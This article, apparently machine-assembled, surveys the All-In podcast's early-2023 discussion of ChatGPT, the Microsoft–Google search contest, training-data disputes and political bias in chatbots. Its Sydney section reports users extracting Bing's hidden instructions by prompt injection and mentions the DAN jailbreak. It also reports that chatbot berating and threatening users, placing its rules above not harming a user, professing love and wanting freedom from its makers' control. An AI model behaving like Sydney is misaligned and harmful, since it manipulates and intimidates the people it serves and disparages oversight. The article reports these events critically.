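# The All-In Podcast on ChatGPT, Bing's Sydney and the AI pause letter, January to March 2023

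## The podcast, its hosts and the AI events of early 2023

All-In is a weekly American podcast in which four technology investors, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, discuss news about business, politics, technology and science. Artificial intelligence made up a growing part of that news in the first three months of 2023. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, had released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of March, Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had each announced a chatbot, and an open letter had called for AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The hosts usually discussed these events within days. They talked about business competition in AI, who controls chatbots' output and, by the end of March, the possible danger to jobs and human control.

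### The show and its hosts

The four started the podcast in 2020. Episodes last about an hour and a half, Calacanis usually moderates, and few episodes from this period have guests. All-In describes the hosts on its page in Apple's podcast directory as "industry veterans, degenerate gamblers & besties". They also argue about many subjects besides AI, and the February episode on the "AI search wars" opens with nearly half an hour on the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines.

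In the first episode of the year, All-In's *2023 Bestie Predictions!* (2023), one of the hosts compared the show to the talk at the bar after a conference, which journalists are always trying to get into, and called it "the exposed back channel" of Silicon Valley. The description is self-flattering, but outsiders have said something similar. The Information, a technology news site, called the hosts representative of "an important branch of Silicon Valley power brokers" after Calacanis and Palihapitiya had answered its fact-checking request with poop emojis. Summify's *Is AI the next great computing platform?* (2023), an automatic summary of the 31 March episode, shows about 396,000 YouTube views, a count that includes people who watched later but excludes audio-only listeners.

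The press was already covering the hosts' friendship with Elon Musk. The online magazine Slate profiled the show in January, and the hosts spent the first ten minutes of their next episode on the article. A week later, one of them was still quoting a headline, preserved by VoiceRank, that called them Musk's "Inner Circle".

The label fits Sacks and Calacanis. Sacks was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal, where he worked with Musk, and he and Calacanis both helped Musk at Twitter in the weeks after Musk bought it in October 2022. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and had since become one of its public critics. He also signed the letter asking for a pause. Sacks and Calacanis were therefore close friends of someone who had a quarrel with OpenAI when they discussed the company.

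Sacks runs the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and made his name in business software. He founded Yammer, a workplace messaging service, and sold it to Microsoft in 2012 for $1.2 billion. So when the hosts asked whether AI would make business software cheap and interchangeable, they were discussing the field he invests in. Goldman (2025) reported that Sacks, who had later become the White House's "AI czar", had produced the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with the policy adviser Sriram Krishnan. The plan has more than 90 recommendations. Calacanis is an angel investor who became well known for his early stake in the taxi company Uber. He puts small sums into very young companies, so a cheap new tool for building products is good for his business.

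Friedberg worked at Google in the 2000s, then left to found the company that became The Climate Corporation, which used weather data to insure and advise farmers. He now runs The Production Board, which builds and funds science companies. He had some inside knowledge of Google, the company that ChatGPT seemed to threaten most, but by 2023 that knowledge was well over a decade old.

Palihapitiya ran the user growth team at Facebook, then left in 2011 and founded the investment firm Social Capital. He had also invested in Musk's SpaceX. When asked in the predictions episode to name the biggest business winner of 2023, he said he would pick something from his own portfolio and chose the rocket maker Relativity Space, adding that he was the only sizeable investor in both companies. The hosts recommend companies they have invested in, and at least in this case Palihapitiya told listeners about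 his stake.

### From ChatGPT's release to the pause letter

ChatGPT had more than a million users within days of its release, according to *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users by January. Bass also explained that ChatGPT was a problem for Google because it answered questions directly and took follow-up questions, whereas a Google search returned a list of links for the user to judge.

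In December 2022 the New York Times reported that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red", an internal alarm about the future of its search business. The newspaper also reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to work on a response. StationLM notes that OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, a neural-network design invented at Google. In December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had declared its own code red to defend ChatGPT.

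At the end of the predictions episode the hosts added breaking news, which All-In's *2023 Bestie Predictions!* lists as a report that OpenAI was in talks to sell existing shares at a valuation of about $29 billion. On 10 January, *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) reported the size of the possible investment, and *Microsoft's potential $10 billion investment in OpenAI should put Google on notice* (Carpenter, 2023) presented it as a warning to Google. When the hosts discussed the deal three days later, they had only leaks to go on. Microsoft confirmed the investment on 23 January, calling it "multiyear" and "multibillion dollar" without naming a sum. The $10 billion figure came from a person familiar with the talks, whom Bass did not name.

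Microsoft had announced 10,000 layoffs less than a week earlier. The technology business as a whole was shrinking that winter because higher interest rates had made money scarce. All-In's *Markets update*, from the start of February, has a segment on a "mass extinction event" among start-ups and a reckoning for the firms that finance them, but no segment on AI. For investors in this position, ChatGPT was the one obvious source of growth, which helps explain why money moved into AI so quickly over the following month.

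On 6 February Google announced Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. On 7 February, at its headquarters in Redmond, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot. According to *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, published in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, the new Bing knew far more about current events than ChatGPT did. Microsoft would say only that the underlying model was more advanced than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Stratechery guessed that it might be GPT-4, which Microsoft confirmed five weeks later. On 8 February Reuters reported a factual error in Google's advertisement for Bard. The botched launch cut the company's share price by 8% in a day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Don't Expect AI To Disrupt Google's Monopoly on Search* (2025).

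Embarrassing coverage of Bing's chatbot followed almost at once. *Notes from Bing Chat*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives a timeline. On 10 February the journalist Benj Edwards described how users had got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney, through prompt injection, a typed message that overrides the developer's instructions. Edwards reported erratic behaviour on 14 February, Willison wrote about hostile replies on 15 February, and on 16 February Kevin Roose published in the New York Times a long conversation that had left him "deeply unsettled". The hosts discussed the chatbot soon afterwards. All-In (2023) dates the episode on Bing Chat to 17 February, and the links in All-In's *Toxic out-of-control trains, regulators, and AI* include a New York Times article on the chatbot from the day before.

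OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March. Willison (2023), in *15th March 2023*, highlighted the part of the launch broadcast in which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman pasted in part of the tax code and had the model answer tax questions step by step, citing the relevant passages. On 23 March the company announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. *Is AI the next great computing platform?* (All-In Podcast Summary, 2023) lists the grocery service Instacart, the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, Shopify and Slack as examples. The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, is dated 22 March. The hosts discussed both the plugins and the letter in their episode of 31 March. The episode's AI discussion began with a blog post that Sacks had written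 with help from GPT-4.

### The episodes

The table lists the episodes alongside these events. Segment topics and start times come from the show's notes. The notes for E110, E112 and E114 are undated, so the dates given for those episodes are estimates based on the weekly schedule and the news articles linked in the notes.

| Episode | Date in 2023 | AI news just before it | AI segment | Starts at |
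|---|---|---|---|---|
| E110 | about 6 January | Report of OpenAI share sale | OpenAI's $29 billion valuation | 1:27:07 |
| E111 | 13 January | Reports of Microsoft's planned investment | Microsoft and OpenAI; the venture capital "hype cycle" | 29:22 |
| E112 | about 20 January | | AI in the drug industry; the best AI business models | 1:17:22 |
| E114 | about 3 February | | None | |
| E115 | 11 February | Launches of Bard and the new Bing | Microsoft against Google | 33:13 |
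| | | | Google's possible response; lawsuits over training data | 45:06 |
| | | | AI's effect on business software and venture capital returns | 1:12:41 |
| E116 | 17 February | Reports on Sydney | Chatbot bias, Bing Chat's strange answers, jailbreaking | 57:27 |
| E117 | 24 February | | AI's effect on business software and "real-world businesses" | 39:05 |
| E118 | 3 March | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to outside developers | Venture capitalists' rush into AI | 6:47 |
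| E122 | 31 March | GPT-4, plugins, the pause letter | Sacks's blog post; plugins | 7:40 |
| | | | AI compared with mobile and the internet; OpenAI or Google as winner | 26:31 |
| | | | Reaching and containing AGI; job losses | 50:19 |

AGI here means artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Jailbreaking means writing a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules.

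The starting times also show roughly how much time the podcast gave to AI. The discussion of Microsoft's investment in All-In's *Microsoft to invest $10B in OpenAI, generative AI hype, America's over-classification problem* lasts about 40 minutes. The three AI segments in All-In's *The AI Search Wars* total 58 minutes, and those in All-In's *Is AI the next great computing platform?* total 69 minutes of an episode of about 85. The increase was uneven. All-In's *Is Davos a grift?* leaves AI to the last segment and links to small specialist firms such as Roboflow, which makes computer vision tools. The AI segment listed in All-In (2023) for 24 February lasts 16 minutes. A week later, with the investor Brad Gerstner as guest, the hosts spent under 19 minutes on AI but put it first, and the subject is described in the notes from All-In (2023) as a "FOMO frenzy", after the fear of missing out.

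The subjects also shifted. Until mid-February, nearly all the segment titles were about companies and returns on investment. The hosts gave a segment to control over a chatbot's answers only after Bing Chat had misbehaved in public, and one to the containment of AGI only after the pause letter. They were following the news, so the order of their topics is weak evidence of what they thought most important.

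The code red does not appear in any of these segment titles or in TubeGraph's detailed machine summary of E115, the episode in which the hosts talked most about Google's predicament. A host may still have used the phrase in passing.

The table covers nine of the quarter's thirteen episodes. The hosts may also have discussed AI in the missing four, E113 and E119 to E121, since Microsoft confirmed its investment in the week of E113 and GPT-4 came out between E119 and E122. The record of what the hosts said consists mostly of machine-made summaries, which are more reliable about what was argued than about who argued it. All-In Podcast Summary's *The AI Search Wars* credits Palihapitiya with a proposal that Google double its traffic acquisition costs, the money it pays Apple, publishers and others to send it searches and advertising, while TubeGraph reports the same proposal without naming anyone.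 Summify's *Toxic out-of-control trains, regulators, and AI* often identifies a speaker only as "one of the hosts", and at one point it gives Sacks two nicknames that plainly belong to Friedberg.

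## AI as a business contest: Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

As investors, the hosts were interested in ChatGPT because it might take business from Google, which had dominated web search for two decades, and because it might open a market for start-ups. They were much more confident that Google was in trouble than that start-ups would succeed.

### The Microsoft deal

By E111, on 13 January, Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer. It had put in $1 billion in 2019 and since committed $2 billion more, according to Fortune (2023). The hosts discussed a further $10 billion investment, on terms the news site Semafor had reported a few days earlier. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its money, and would then hold a 49% stake.

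On those terms, OpenAI would have to make about $13.3 billion in profit before Microsoft recovered its $10 billion, and in early 2023 OpenAI was losing money. But TubeGraph notes that part of the investment would come as credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft was therefore risking less than $10 billion, since the credits would cost it only what it spent running the servers. They would also tie a fast-growing customer to Azure.

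The hosts admired the technology. They thought generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) was in a venture capital "hype cycle" like those around mobile phones and cloud computing, in which investors were too enthusiastic about a technology with real value. They rated it well above virtual reality and web3, the attempt to rebuild internet services on blockchains. But they questioned the prices investors were paying and whether a start-up could make money at all. They saw OpenAI as a proxy for Microsoft, and Google and Facebook could afford to build their own models, so a small company that trained a large model would be competing with some of the richest firms in the world.

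A company could instead rent a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and build a product on top, but its competitors can rent the same model. According to All-In Podcast Summary, Palihapitiya suggested owning data that nobody else has and continuing to improve the model through reinforcement learning, here meaning further training on people's reactions to its output. The hosts gave the example of a biotech company with private screening results on cancers. The advice is sound, but it suits large companies at least as well as small ones, because the sources of such feedback that the hosts mentioned include Gmail and Microsoft's email service, according to Summify's summary of the All-In episode.

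### Why a direct answer threatens search advertising

Four weeks later, Microsoft and Google were competing openly. Microsoft had launched its new Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). Google's reply had gone badly. In an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers in Chile had taken in 2004. According to TubeGraph, the hosts said that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12% as a result. The more usual figure of 8% covers only 8 February. The shares fell another 4% the next day, so 12% is about right for the two days.

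The hosts thought chatbots threatened Google's advertising income, which was a bigger problem than one wrong answer. Google sells places among its search results to advertisers, who pay when somebody clicks. If a chatbot's direct answer is good enough, the user has no reason to click on anything, and Google earns nothing. Google had for years given "one-box" answers to simple questions such as cinema times, but a chatbot could answer almost any question directly.

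The hosts pointed out that an advertisement can be the best search result, because it takes someone who wants to buy something straight to a seller. People who click on a poor link tend to return to the search page, and a good advertisement spares them that. Google earns a disproportionate share of its money from such searches, which makes the threat from chatbots look smaller. If a chatbot explains the causes of a war, Google loses a page on which it would probably have sold no advertising, but someone looking for car insurance still has to end up at an insurer.

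Microsoft had almost nothing to lose. The hosts put Google's share of search at 93%. Natural 20's *AI Search Wars Go Scorched Earth*, a newsletter item on the episode, quotes Palihapitiya as saying that Microsoft was looking at that share and asking how it could "scorch the earth". Google would then have to "decay the quality of their business model to compete". This could work without Microsoft winning, since the hosts estimated that a loss of even five or six points of market share would put heavy pressure on Google's valuation. Fortune (2023) had raised the same possibility on the day of the Bing launch, and added that Google could not match ChatGPT's 647 million user interactions a month without releasing Bard to the public.

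### What an answer costs

The hosts also roughly estimated the computing cost of answering a search with a chatbot. They put it at about 30 cents per result for GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, twelve times the 2.5 cents for a Google search. They concluded that the cost had to fall tenfold before AI search could spread widely.

The 30-cent figure is almost certainly too high. OpenAI was then selling its best GPT-3 model to developers for 2 cents per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thousand tokens make about 750 words, so a 300-word answer cost a developer less than one cent. OpenAI may have been selling at a loss, but it is very unlikely that it charged only a thirtieth of its costs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in December that a whole chat cost a single-digit number of cents on average.

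The hosts' figures are also inconsistent. TubeGraph gives their estimate for Google's whole volume as 8 to 20 billion, presumably dollars a year. At 30 cents each, that would pay for 27 to 67 billion answers, but Google handles trillions of searches a year. For two trillion searches, the extra 27.5 cents per answer would come to $550 billion, nearly twice Alphabet's entire revenue in 2022. Dividing the hosts' total by two trillion searches instead gives 0.4 to 1 cent per answer, which fits OpenAI's price list. So 30 cents per answer was implausibly high, but the total was plausible, and Google could have afforded it, though it would have hurt profits.

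They were right that costs would fall, but too cautious about how soon. They expected Microsoft's spending on Azure, specialised chips and cheaper energy to bring the tenfold reduction over the next few years. Willison noted in *OpenAI* that on 1 March, eighteen days after the episode, OpenAI began selling the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of its previous best GPT-3 model. OpenAI's costs may not have fallen as much as its price, and the new model may have been smaller. Still, the price cut left little time for expensive computing to protect Google.

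### Paying more for traffic

The boldest proposal for Google in E115, which All-In Podcast Summary attributes to Palihapitiya, was to double its traffic acquisition costs and demand exclusivity in return. Google already paid Apple billions of dollars to be the default search engine on the iPhone. Under the plan, Apple and others would send their searches only to Google, and publishers would have to block competitors' AI programs from reading their pages. A chatbot gives worse answers when it cannot read the current web, so the payments would weaken Bing as well as bring Google traffic.

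Doubling the payments to head off a competitor with a few per cent of the market would also have used up roughly two-thirds of Alphabet's 2022 operating profit. The company paid about $49 billion in traffic acquisition costs that year and made an operating profit of about $75 billion.

The legal risk was worse, because the US Justice Department had sued Google in 2020 over these payments, arguing that they shut out other search engines. The case came to trial in September 2023, and Nadella was one of the witnesses. *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported that, eight months after challenging Google, he complained that he could not even brush his teeth without feeling its search power. If Google had followed the advice, it would have gone into that trial having just bought more exclusivity.

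In the same episode, the hosts also suggested that regulators would find it harder to argue that Google was a monopoly if Microsoft really competed with it in search. This has held up better than their other remark about regulation.

### Who should pay for the training data

The plan to pay publishers bore on a dispute the hosts had been having since January over whether AI companies owe anything to the people whose work their models learn from. In E111 they looked at an answer from ChatGPT about restaurants in the Napa Valley. It drew on the review site Yelp without linking to it, so Yelp would get no visitor. They then discussed fair use, the rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh several factors, and the hosts concentrated on the effect on the market for the original, which seems to count against a chatbot that replaces a visit to Yelp.

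One view in the episode was that AI services must cite their sources, link to them and get permission. The hosts also discussed an "ai.txt" file, modelled on the robots.txt file that websites use to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Websites would use the new file to tell AI companies whether they may use the site's data and how they should pay for it. But robots.txt works only because search engines choose to respect it. They have a reason to do so because websites want the visitors they send, while a chatbot that sends no visitors has less to offer websites in exchange for their data.

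By E115 this had become a "heated debate", according to All-In Podcast Summary. Calacanis, who had once run a network of blogs, argued for the creators. He cited the photo agency Getty Images, which was suing over the use of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Friedberg and others replied that new technology eventually overcomes such claims.

Both sides could point to precedents. Summify's summary of the All-In episode lists Napster, the music-sharing service that lawsuits shut down, and YouTube, which survived a suit from the media company Viacom. YouTube developed Content ID, which recognises copyrighted material in uploaded videos and lets the owner block it or take the advertising revenue. The comparison is weaker for chatbots because Content ID can match a clip to a recording, whereas nobody can easily trace a sentence from ChatGPT to the pages that shaped it.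 The hosts did find one search engine, Neeva, that cited its sources sentence by sentence. That works when a program looks up pages to answer a question, but it doesn't help authors whose work was used in training.

The hosts were still arguing about this in May 2024, when they spent about nine minutes on fair use and creators' rights in *In conversation with Sam Altman*. The largest settlement came in 2025, in a suit by book authors against Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. A federal judge ruled that June that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Calacanis's side could cite the payment, but this judge sided with Friedberg on the question the hosts had argued about, whether a company needs permission to train on someone's work.

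### Small teams, cheap software and the rush to invest

Investors had a more personal reason to worry about AI, because much of the money in venture capital over the previous fifteen years had come from business software sold by subscription. This software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, so a company that gets ahead can charge high prices for a long time. In E115 the hosts asked what would happen if software became cheap to write too.

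The hosts cited a 50% gain in productivity for programmers who used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI coding assistant, and imagined a team of five to ten engineers building a competitor to the payments company Stripe. With hardly any costs, the team could charge much less. Others would copy it, and prices would fall until customers had most of the benefit. The hosts spoke of "margin destruction" for middlemen and thought that total profits might shrink even as the number of products grew rapidly. If so, fewer software companies would become as large as venture funds need them to be.

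The hosts' evidence falls far short of supporting the Stripe example. If each programmer gets 50% more done, a company still needs two-thirds of its programmers to do the same work, and Stripe had about 7,000 employees. A payments company also needs licences, agreements with banks and years of fraud data, which Copilot cannot provide. The general argument is stronger for simpler products, where customers pay mostly for the code. The hosts, especially Sacks, were at least arguing against their own interests. They returned to the subject in E117.

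Investors were pouring money into AI start-ups, driven by the fear of missing out that the hosts discussed with Gerstner in E118. The fear has some basis, because a venture fund can lose its whole stake in most of its companies and still do well if one becomes enormous, so missing that one costs more than several bad bets. But every fund reasons this way, and together they push up prices that the hosts had already found hard to justify in January. OpenAI's price cut that same week made AI products cheaper to build for every start-up and its competitors.

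### OpenAI or Google?

By 31 March, when the hosts recorded E122, OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT plugins had given them a new reason to think the company might win. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT plugins*, wrote on launch day that plugins could "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups". A developer describes a service to ChatGPT, which can then use that service when a request requires it. A user could ask ChatGPT to plan a week's meals, count the calories, order the ingredients and book a restaurant table for one night. One plugin browsed the web, which gave ChatGPT access to information from after 2021 that the model lacked. Another let a company connect its own documents.

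The hosts compared this with Apple's App Store and wondered whether it might be as important as the internet. According to TubeGraph, they reasoned that developers would want to be on ChatGPT because it already had so many users. Their services would make it more useful, which would bring more users, and OpenAI would learn from all of them. Automation services such as Zapier already connected programs, but only the 5% or so of people who like tinkering used them, whereas anybody can type a request. Plugins also threatened the searches that make Google money. If a chatbot finds the insurer and completes the purchase, the user doesn't click an ad and the advertiser doesn't pay Google. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT’s ‘iPhone Moment’ Poses a New Threat to Google* (2023) made a similar case three days later.

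The hosts credited Google with better talent, more data and more resources than OpenAI. It had the transcripts of YouTube's videos and the contents of Gmail and Google Docs, and it could offer a chatbot to billions of people through Android phones and the Chrome browser. The hosts expected Facebook and Apple to wall off their data too, in "little islands", although smaller services might have to join ChatGPT because their competitors had.

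The hosts thought Google might lose because it had been "caught completely flat-footed", which they put down to fear of regulators and a desire to protect its revenue. According to All-In Podcast Summary, Friedberg stressed regulatory scrutiny and bureaucracy, while Palihapitiya blamed middle managers, who can slow a large company down whatever its chief executive wants. Summify records that the hosts also discussed whether Google's co-founder Sergey Brin might come back to lead the work on AI. There was good evidence for the hosts' diagnosis. Fortune recalled that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared it an "A.I.-first" company in 2016, yet ChatGPT still took it by surprise. In the years between, Google had concentrated on uses that the public never saw as AI, such as choosing advertisements and recommending videos.

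The diagnosis explained why Google had been slow but was much less useful for predicting how it would behave once it was frightened. The code red had already shown that management could move people quickly.

### How the contest turned out

OpenAI and Google were both still competing in late 2026. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet said a month later that its Gemini app, formerly Bard, had passed 1 billion monthly users. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so OpenAI's lead is larger than the difference between the two figures, but Google has gained a lot of ground since its botched Bard advertisement. The distribution advantages that the hosts listed in E122 were real, and middle management did not stop Google from using them.

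Plugins failed, and OpenAI withdrew them in the spring of 2024, about a year after their launch. It tried the idea again in October 2025 with apps inside ChatGPT. The hosts had recognized something OpenAI badly wanted to build, but they overrated the first version.

The collapse of search advertising has not come either. Liz Reid, who runs Google's search business, says that "people are adopting more tools and search is growing", in an interview that StationLM transcribes. She has an interest in saying so, but Google has also been confident enough to adopt the kind of search that the hosts feared Microsoft would use against it. On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a radio programme from May 2026, describes a Google search that gives AI-written answers instead of links. The programme focuses more on the threat to the web than on any threat to Google. In E115 the hosts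 asked how publishers would earn anything if AI summarised their work without sending them readers, and that question now looks more urgent than whether Google will survive.

The hosts were still worried about Google in 2025. In one episode that year, according to TubeGraph, they discussed a $100 billion drop in its market value as a sign that investors expected its share of search to shrink, and Palihapitiya wanted Gemini to become the main way into everything Google offers.

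ChatGPT helped Google in court. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search. When he decided on remedies a year later, he let Google keep Chrome and go on paying for default placement, partly because he expected AI to bring new competition. Bloomberg Law reports that the hosts of another podcast, Acquired, have argued that Bard's dreadful launch therefore ended up helping Google. The All-In hosts had suggested something very similar about regulators in February 2023. However, the judge forbade exclusive contracts, which rules out the central part of the plan to double traffic acquisition costs.

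When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company rather than 49%. The stake was worth some $135 billion, around ten times what Microsoft had invested. Nadella and Altman discussed the investment and revenue sharing that month on Gerstner's podcast BG2, in the episode *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*. Bing, which was meant to challenge Google, gained hardly any of the search market. Three months after the restructuring, technology shares fell sharply, and Roytburg (2026) wrote that investors might be starting to see OpenAI as a source of systemic risk for the large technology companies that had bet on it.

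## Bing's Sydney and who controls what a chatbot says

Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, insulted and threatened users. The hosts discussed it in E116, on 17 February, but they seem to have been more interested in the rules meant to control a chatbot's behaviour. They asked who writes those rules and whether the rules give its answers a political slant.

### What Sydney did

In one exchange, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The film had been in cinemas since December 2022, but the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the film had not come out. When the user corrected it, the chatbot called the user wrong, confused and rude, and suggested that the user apologise.

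Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the chatbot's hidden instructions on Twitter. When he asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found this and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It also told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him. ChatGPT could not have looked him up, because it had no access to the web. Every published incident added to what Bing's chatbot could find about its critics.

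The most famous conversation took place on 14 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described spending two hours testing the limits of what the chatbot would say. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality people hide, and asked the chatbot to describe its own without any filter. It wrote that it was tired of the Bing team's control and wanted to be alive. When he pressed it about extreme acts, it listed engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and then a safety filter deleted the message. After about an hour, it said that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave ordinary shopping advice with links, then went back to talking about love.

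Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. This is plausible, because a language model predicts what comes next from all the text in front of it, and after an hour that text was mostly about secret desires. Roose suggested that the model might have been drawing on science fiction about an AI seducing a human. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty a day. The next day, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) described Microsoft and OpenAI as racing to reassure the public.

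### How the hosts took it

The segment on chatbots probably began with political bias and turned to Sydney later. Calacanis introduced "AI Ethics and Bias" as an item that politicians had not got to yet, and less than five minutes into the segment Palihapitiya was talking about chatbots' political leanings. In the links in All-In's *E116*, which mostly follow the order of the conversation, an article calling ChatGPT Democratic propaganda comes before Roose's.

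One host distrusted Roose's reporting and questioned how well the New York Times covers technology, according to Summify's *E116*. Earlier in the episode, the hosts had attacked the mainstream press for its coverage of a toxic train derailment in Ohio. But there was little reason to doubt what the chatbot had written, because the Times had published the full transcript of Roose's conversation and other users had posted threats and insults they had received from it. A fairer objection is that Roose had provoked the chatbot, as he admitted in the article.

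The hosts also recalled Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Tay is a good reason to think that Microsoft should have been more careful with Sydney. But it doesn't help much to explain what went wrong, because Tay picked up its language from hostile users, while Sydney became hostile to a user who wanted to see a film.

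The hosts concluded that Bing's chatbot was "not ready for prime time". Roose, a reporter whom one of them distrusted, had reached much the same conclusion. A week earlier, they had discussed how much pressure the product would put on Google.

### Sacks's argument about hidden rules

The hosts' main evidence of bias was that ChatGPT would write a poem about Joe Biden but not one about Donald Trump. Users had also found a jailbreak known as DAN, and the hosts took ChatGPT's unfiltered answers as further evidence of how much the filters blocked.

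The hosts said the refusals came from a "trust and safety layer". Social networks usually call the department that moderates posts "trust and safety", and the hosts linked OpenAI's rules to Twitter's. They considered Twitter's former moderators heavily biased because of the "Twitter Files", internal documents that Musk, a friend of Sacks, had opened to chosen journalists.

Sacks's worry is stronger than the poems suggest. A reader who distrusts one search result can try the next, but a chatbot gives a single answer, and the user cannot see whether the rules have kept something out of it. A few employees write those rules. Nobody outside the company chose these employees, and they may well share a political outlook. ChatGPT already had a vast audience, including many students, and other companies were about to build products on the same models, so a large part of the public could come to take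 one group's opinions for neutral fact.

*All-In E116* (2023), a machine-made summary, reports that Sacks called this "the power to rewrite history" and "a godlike power". The attribution is based only on that summary, but the words fit what Sacks has said since. The hosts compared the power to that of Stalin, whose censors retouched photographs to remove people he had purged.

Two poems are not enough evidence for all of that. ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and a refusal does not have to come from a rule about Trump. OpenAI trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, and a model trained to avoid hateful or divisive material may also refuse requests that mention a name that often appears near it. Bass (2023) reported in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone* that on 16 February, the day before the episode came out, OpenAI promised to reduce "both glaring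 and subtle biases" and to let users customise ChatGPT. The company also published some of its instructions to the people who rated answers, which told them not to favour any political group.

Later evidence gave Sacks more support. The researcher David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and found in 2024 that most came out left of centre. The raw models underneath did not, which suggests that the lean comes from later training, although their answers were too incoherent for Rozado to be sure. In February 2024 Google suspended part of Gemini's image generator after it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that made no sense, so millions of users could produce false pictures of history even if nobody intended it.

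The claim about belief has some support too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people wrote more in favour of that side, and their own opinions, surveyed afterwards, moved the same way. The influence was measurable, but it was on one fairly low-stakes question and fell far short of reprogramming a society.

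### Competition, disclosure and the law

The other hosts mostly trusted the market to deal with the problem. *E116* (2025), a web page that scores the hosts' predictions, quotes Palihapitiya as expecting "3 or 4 or 5 or 10" competing versions of these tools. Some would have filters that showed their political leanings, and users would choose among the versions. Friedberg compared AI with earlier media and expected censorship battles with government agencies and claims of bias, which he thought would pass as different systems found different audiences. He also argued that the ability to build a rival to ChatGPT would spread "faster than we realize".

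Friedberg was right about the spread of AI models. By June 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million, according to *E116*. None of the main chatbots has the switch for political leanings, and their makers prefer to promise neutrality. Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, thought the idea was a mistake. Fortune (2023) reported that he feared "a fragmented A.I. universe" that would deepen the divisions already caused by social media and cable news. By then Musk was reportedly planning an AI that was "based", a conservative term for the opposite of "woke".

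Musk's chatbot, Grok, shows a problem with relying on competition. In February 2025, users found that its hidden instructions included one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Musk's company, xAI, blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Sacks had warned about this kind of hidden rule, and Grok had one even though it was sold as the alternative to biased chatbots. Users found the rule because they could get Grok to show its instructions, so disclosure did more good than competition in this case.

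Chatbot makers disclose more than they did in 2023. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude apps, and OpenAI publishes a long document on how its models should behave. Outsiders can use such documents to check a chatbot against its maker's stated rules, but not to find a slant that the model picked up in training and that nobody wrote down.

Calacanis favoured citations like those of the search engine Neeva and predicted that Bard would offer them too, which it did, though unevenly. The hosts also discussed a test that asked ChatGPT and Neeva about a notorious figure's "good ideas". ChatGPT filtered its reply, while Neeva's was more factual and more disturbing, according to Summify. Citations let readers check a chatbot's claims, but they don't help when the chatbot refuses a request, such as one for a poem.

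Just before turning to chatbots, the hosts had discussed Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The Supreme Court was about to hear *Gonzalez v. Google*, on whether the provision also protects YouTube's recommendations. The hosts feared that a ruling against Google would lead nervous companies to delete more content. Section 230 may not protect chatbots, because they write the text themselves. Matt Perault, of the University of North Carolina, argued that it does not cover AI-generated content, and debated the point with Jess Miers of the industry group Chamber of Progress on Lawfare's podcast. At the *Gonzalez* hearing, four days after E116, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that text an AI composes falls outside the protection, using poetry as an example. The court later decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

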